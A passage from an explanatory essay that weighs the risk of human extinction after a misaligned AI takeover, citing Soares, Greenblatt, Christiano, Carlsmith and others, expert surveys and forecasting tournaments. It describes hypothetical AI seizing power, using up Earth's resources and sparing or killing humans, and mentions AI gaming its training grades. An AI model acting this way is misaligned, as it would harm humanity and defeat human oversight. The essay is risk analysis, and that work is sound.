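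Soares also suggests that an AI could burn plants and animals as fuel, or surround the Sun with machines that collect its light, which would freeze the Earth. Paul Christiano, replying in the comments, thinks that damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is more plausible and more important.

They agree with each other and with Greenblatt that people would die if an AI had effectively all the power and no reason at all to keep them alive. This is a strong argument, since people need a narrow range of temperatures and a lot of farmland, and such an AI would have no reason to preserve either as its industry expanded. They disagree about whether an AI would really have no reason to keep people alive.

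### Dying out

An expert quoted by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, expects that humanity could lose all its power and go extinct either quickly or gradually. A gradual extinction might begin like the decline of horses, whose numbers, as Soares points out, fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Most owners no longer had a reason to breed and feed them. Similarly, if human work became worthless and states stopped looking after people, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and food.

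People can grow their own food and have children without an owner's permission. A farming village can survive indefinitely without wages if it keeps its fields, its water and a tolerable climate. It would die out only if the AI's industry took one of these away or the villagers had too few children.

A decline through low birth rates would also be very slow. If the world's population halved every 30 years, it would take more than six centuries to fall from 8 billion to 4,000. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a population that can no longer reproduce isn't yet extinct, and that technology might still save it. Low birth rates therefore better explain how humanity could become small and poor than how it could disappear.

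The usual reasons for optimism about recovery are weaker here, though. Grey and Segerie cite research that found civilisation is extremely unlikely to collapse permanently. But unlike survivors of a nuclear war, survivors under a dominant AI could rebuild only if it let them.

### Reasons to spare people

The best reason to expect humans to survive is that a dominant AI would have to give up very little to keep them alive. Greenblatt estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A month's delay would matter little to an AI that plans to use the resources of other galaxies for billions of years, since a month is about a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it would eventually control.

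Christiano's own range is from a billionth to a trillionth. He says a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would happily spend more than that on many things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. So an AI that cared even very slightly about people might save them.

Training might leave an AI with such concern by accident, because people are so prominent in its training data. Soares doubts this, because he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's article puts the chance that training produces the right sort of concern at about 1 per cent, partly because an AI that had learned to care about people properly would probably not have taken over. That is a good reason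 not to expect much concern, but it is a less convincing reason to rule out slight concern, since an AI could take over and still not want to hurt people.

Slight concern for humans may not be enough to save them, however. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy. An AI that simply picks whatever it values most will choose an extra galaxy full of something it likes much better over living humans, just as a collector who likes coins far more than stamps spends all her money on coins. People are safe only if the AI will give up a tiny share of its resources for them no matter how much it could do with that share. Many humans have scruples of this kind and would not kill a stranger for any sum, but it is unknown whether a trained AI would have them.

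The AI might also keep people alive in ways they would hate. Greenblatt points out that it could destroy the oceans and all wildlife while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something similar to humans, but he expects that it would then build an imitation that suited it better. He compares this to people who protect nature, who might one day redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. He counts replacing humans with an imitation as a case in which the AI kills us.

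Bargains with an AI could help people most before a takeover, when they still have work, computers and legal rights to offer. A dominant AI would have no need to honour those bargains. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn the matter they are made of into a better trading partner. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might be able to trade humans' survival to an alien civilisation that cared about them, if it ever met one. Only a small fraction of alien civilisations would need to care, but no one has found any.

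An AI might also spare people because it was unsure whether its victory was real. Current models often suspect that they are being tested, and a more powerful one might suspect that it was in a simulation built to see how it treated a defeated humanity. Christiano suggests that humans could deliberately create such simulations and reward the AIs that behaved kindly. Even an unlikely reward could be enough. Suppose that sparing people took a billionth of the AI's resources, and that the AI saw one chance in 100,000 of a reward worth a thousandth of its resources. The expected reward would then be ten times what the AI would give up.

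But an AI could just as easily imagine a judge who rewards ruthlessness. People who wanted to survive would have an obvious motive to reward kindness, so the two judges may not be equally likely, but this is a very weak reason for confidence. Soares finds arguments from aliens and simulations relatively implausible, but he admits that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo or on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer". He has not tried hard to work out which outcome is most likely.

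Competition between AIs could outweigh all of these reasons. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose a war. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would win quickly. If Christiano is right, several rival AIs could be more dangerous to human survival than one secure AI, even though people would have more chance to play rivals off against each other.

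### Estimates of the death toll

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, extinction is about 25 per cent likely and about half of the people then alive would die on average. He counts only extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, so his figure mostly excludes a slow decline. He counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their mind into a very different person's without their consent.

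| Cause | Wider death toll | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | about a quarter of people die on average | 5% |

The figures in the bottom row assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

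To estimate the danger from industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, whether from its own concern or from trade. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason is not enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or neglects something it cares about so little. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that people are safe from this danger. He raises that to roughly 75 per cent because the AI might care about people much more, or might not want to expand quickly.

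The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. The commenter who doubted that training would produce concern thinks the chance of any such reason, including trade with aliens, is at most 10 to 15 per cent. If the figure is 12 per cent instead of 85, the chance that people are safe falls from about 70 per cent to about 10. Nobody has measured this probability or knows how to, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

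Others have made similar guesses. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50 per cent. Another commenter on Soares's post gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. That makes extinction about 33 per cent likely. The commenter later decided that both outcomes were notably less likely. These estimates support one another only weakly, because they rely on much the same arguments.

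On Greenblatt's figures, about three-quarters of the probability that people assign to extinction after an AI takeover should move to disempowerment without extinction. If someone thought a takeover was 20 per cent likely, extinction would account for 5 percentage points and disempowerment for the other 15. The sceptical commenter would keep most of the 20 points on extinction. Even when humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which is nearly 3 billion at today's population.

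Greenblatt thinks the difference between 25 and 90 per cent should hardly affect what people do about AI, since a takeover would be terrible anyway. Shulman had taken a different view in the comments on Soares's earlier post, where he treated it as a question of honesty. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He argues that telling them a takeover would almost certainly kill them, if that's false, would be like a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. He seems right, and the distinction also matters to anyone deciding how much to sacrifice to avoid a takeover.

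### Living by permission

If a dominant AI spares people at first, they are safe only while it continues to spare them. Nobody can overrule it if it later wants their land or builds a successor that cares less about them. If the chance of something like this happening were 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of people surviving for 1,000 years would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

An AI with a lasting goal of keeping people alive would be much safer than one that kept them alive only while they were useful, since it would have a reason to protect the goal from change and pass it on to its successors. But both might treat people equally well at first, and people might not discover which kind they had until they stopped being useful.

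## How likely the whole chain is

If each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each it is about 33 per cent, and at 50 per cent each about 3 per cent. So a person can think each step is probably true and still expect the conclusion to be false.

The multiplication works only if each figure is conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of a step if all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose automation is 80 per cent likely, an explosion is 50 per cent likely given automation, and dominance is 40 per cent likely given an explosion. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If each step can only follow the one before, their overall probabilities are 80, 40 and 16 per cent. Multiplying those gives 5 per cent, which is too low because it counts the doubt about automation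 three times and the doubt about an explosion twice.

People can easily make a milder version of this mistake by judging the danger of misaligned aims as if laboratories would keep working at the pace of 2026. Their estimate will probably be too low, because an explosion would make misaligned aims, as well as dominance, more likely. The links can also reduce the risk. If early AI systems misbehaved badly enough in public, governments might stop the research before the later steps.

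Earlier sections give estimates for some steps in the chain. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 per cent chance that, after automation, AI would make at least three years of progress in one year, and Greenblatt guesses that extinction is 25 per cent likely if misaligned AI takes over. If automation is certain to happen eventually, these two figures multiply to 15 per cent. Dominance and misaligned aims are harder to estimate, but if each is 50 per cent likely, the probability of the whole chain is just under 4 per cent. If extinction after a takeover were 90 per cent likely instead of 25, the result would be 13.5 per cent.

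The chain is only one way AI could cause extinction, so an estimate of the total risk has to include the others. A superintelligence that took decades to arrive could still have fatal aims, and people could hand over control gradually. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of happening, the total risk would be nearly 10 per cent.

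### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of such steps is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

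| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
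| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the premises requires an intelligence explosion, and the argument's conclusion is disempowerment rather than extinction. Multiplying the 5.4 per cent in the fifth row by Greenblatt's 25 per cent gives a probability of extinction of a little over 1 per cent.

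In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. His first two premises have also become much more likely since he wrote them, because companies now sell AI agents that work on long projects and AI has proved famous theorems. If both premises were certain and his other probabilities stayed the same, the overall estimate would be about 10 per cent.

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the exact numbers. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Splitting the argument into many premises can also distort the answer. People hesitate to call anything more than 90 per cent likely, and ten premises at 90 per cent each give only 35 per cent, so a writer can make almost any conclusion look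 improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent, but this is a weak check because he was trying to keep his figures consistent. He also points out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

It is also hard to know how to use probabilities that are themselves very uncertain. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent and argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.2 per cent. The average, about 10 per cent, is wrong in both cases, but it is still the right figure for a single decision. If one bottle has a 20 per cent chance of being poisoned and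 another has a 0.2 per cent chance, someone who picks between them at random has about a 10 per cent chance of drinking poison.

### Asking what would have to go right

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection that could let humanity survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aimed to do so. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the risk is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed.

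They work out the result for several imaginary people, who give each layer these chances of success:

| Person | Barrier | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
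| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5 per cent. If extremely powerful AI has even a 20 per cent chance of arriving, keeping the risk below 5 per cent requires at least a 75 per cent chance that safe goals or oversight will work. But their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and include a drastic fall in population, or a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, as destruction.

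Both methods multiply probabilities, but vague doubt about a step in Carlsmith's argument lowers the estimated risk, while vague doubt about a layer of protection raises it. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to the paper, says the second method starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity. That is a large assumption, and many people would start from humanity's long record of survival instead. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* calls an AI takeover "plausible but not guaranteed" and suggests that its likelihood depends strongly on how probable one thought world-destroying events were to begin with.

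The layers may also fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that people will probably use AI to oversee AI. If half of the promising oversight methods need aligned AI, that half will be useless once alignment has failed. The moderate optimist's chance that oversight works then falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the risk rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. On the other hand, there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Four more layers, each with an even chance of working, would reduce the risk from 6.25 to 0.39 per cent. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on these unknown layers or, probably, on the total risk.

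Strengthening one layer can weaken another. Grossi imagines a ban that slows human research but doesn't hold, so that powerful AI arrives later, mostly through recursive self-improvement, and people understand it less well. Cappelen and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a safety system prevents an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Multiplying fixed probabilities leaves out these effects, which matter most to anyone choosing a policy.

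### What experts say

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong, while sceptics said the companies have an incentive to impress investors.

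The 25 were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the totals. "20 out of 25" is a count of people who think the risk is serious, not an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

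In a much larger survey in 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100 per cent between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median researcher gave about 5 per cent to the worst, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. This option could also cover a permanent dictatorship, so the 5 per cent is not an estimate of extinction alone. The survey also predates most of the evidence about automated research.

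The Forecasting Research Institute has put more specific questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The table's figures for 2100 come from a tournament in late 2022. The other row comes from a survey of a different panel in May and June 2026, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Event caused by AI | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
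| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about a serious accident but much less worried about extinction. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about whether harm from AI would grow until it killed everyone, which the last three steps of the argument cover.

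Discussion doesn't seem to reduce the disagreement much. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent.

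Some well-informed people have become much more worried. In November 2026 Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that AI is learning to game the grading in its training. His timing fits the AI Futures Project's forecast of very advanced AI before 2028. But "high" is imprecise, and a takeover might not cause extinction. Christiano had earlier guessed that a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. His opinion can't settle the question, though he knows the subject far better than most of the people in the surveys.

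### Why the numbers are weak

Small differences in wording can change an answer severalfold. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median was four times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that both sides of the public debate use words such as "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely. Researchers can also misdescribe their own results. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about its expert panel, the institute had presented 23 per cent as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the panel's members had been predicting what share of their colleagues would choose that scenario. The institute corrected its report.

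Estimates of the risk also depend on who gives them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem in his own case, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who share his concern.

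Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that these probabilities have no sound basis and are "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no earlier case resembles extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and control.

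Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a group whose median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the group also put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. The group's success at predicting test scores a year ahead is little evidence that these estimates are right.

Errors in forecasts of rare events are also almost impossible to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster scored better. A forecaster could therefore overestimate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

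Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, though not to the forecasts as research or to companies using them. They argue that a government should be able to explain its reasons to the people its restrictions burden. This is a strong argument against banning something because a survey produced a median estimate of 5 per cent. But it doesn't show that the risk is small, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes almost the opposite problem, which is that studies of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for setting limits, partly because they usually express uncertainty through stories and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

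CSET, the Georgetown research group, suggests a way to report ignorance separately from chance. Say you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its "plausibility" is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. A single probability, such as 1/3, doesn't show how far apart these numbers are. Extinction from an intelligence explosion would probably get a low belief and a much higher plausibility, since there is little direct evidence for the later steps and little that rules them out. Reporting both numbers is more honest than reporting only 5 per cent, but it still isn't enough to decide how much to spend on prevention.

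### How likely is likely enough

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient. Price applies the same reasoning to AI by comparing it with air travel, which has about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI.

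That limit seems too low. Airlines can measure their accident rate because they make millions of similar flights, but nobody could tell whether the risk from AI was one in ten million or zero. A limit that strict might also require action on many far-fetched scenarios. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable for tiny probabilities, but answers that the estimates for AI are far from tiny.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action to reduce it. Christiano's "high risk" could well reach that threshold, but the tournament experts' 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would fall short, because it comes to less than 1 per cent for each five-year period if the risk is spread evenly.

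The threshold for a live possibility should lie between these extremes. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, or around 400,000 a year. The yearly figure is hundreds of times the number of deaths in air crashes, which governments work hard to prevent. A risk of one in a thousand this century would still mean 8 million expected deaths, so that seems a reasonable threshold for extinction, provided there is also a known mechanism and some evidence. Most of the median estimates above are higher, although a sceptic who distrusts all of them could consistently put the risk lower.

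*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post by a philosopher, says that people who dismiss AI risk should make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. The claim that the risk is negligible would need strong evidence, and ignoring a non-negligible risk is hard to defend when everyone's life is at stake.

How probable a risk must be to justify a response also depends on the response. A risk of one in a thousand could easily justify the reporting rules that GovAI recommends. A worldwide ban on AI research might require intrusive enforcement, so justifying it would require a much higher probability and good reason to think the ban would work.
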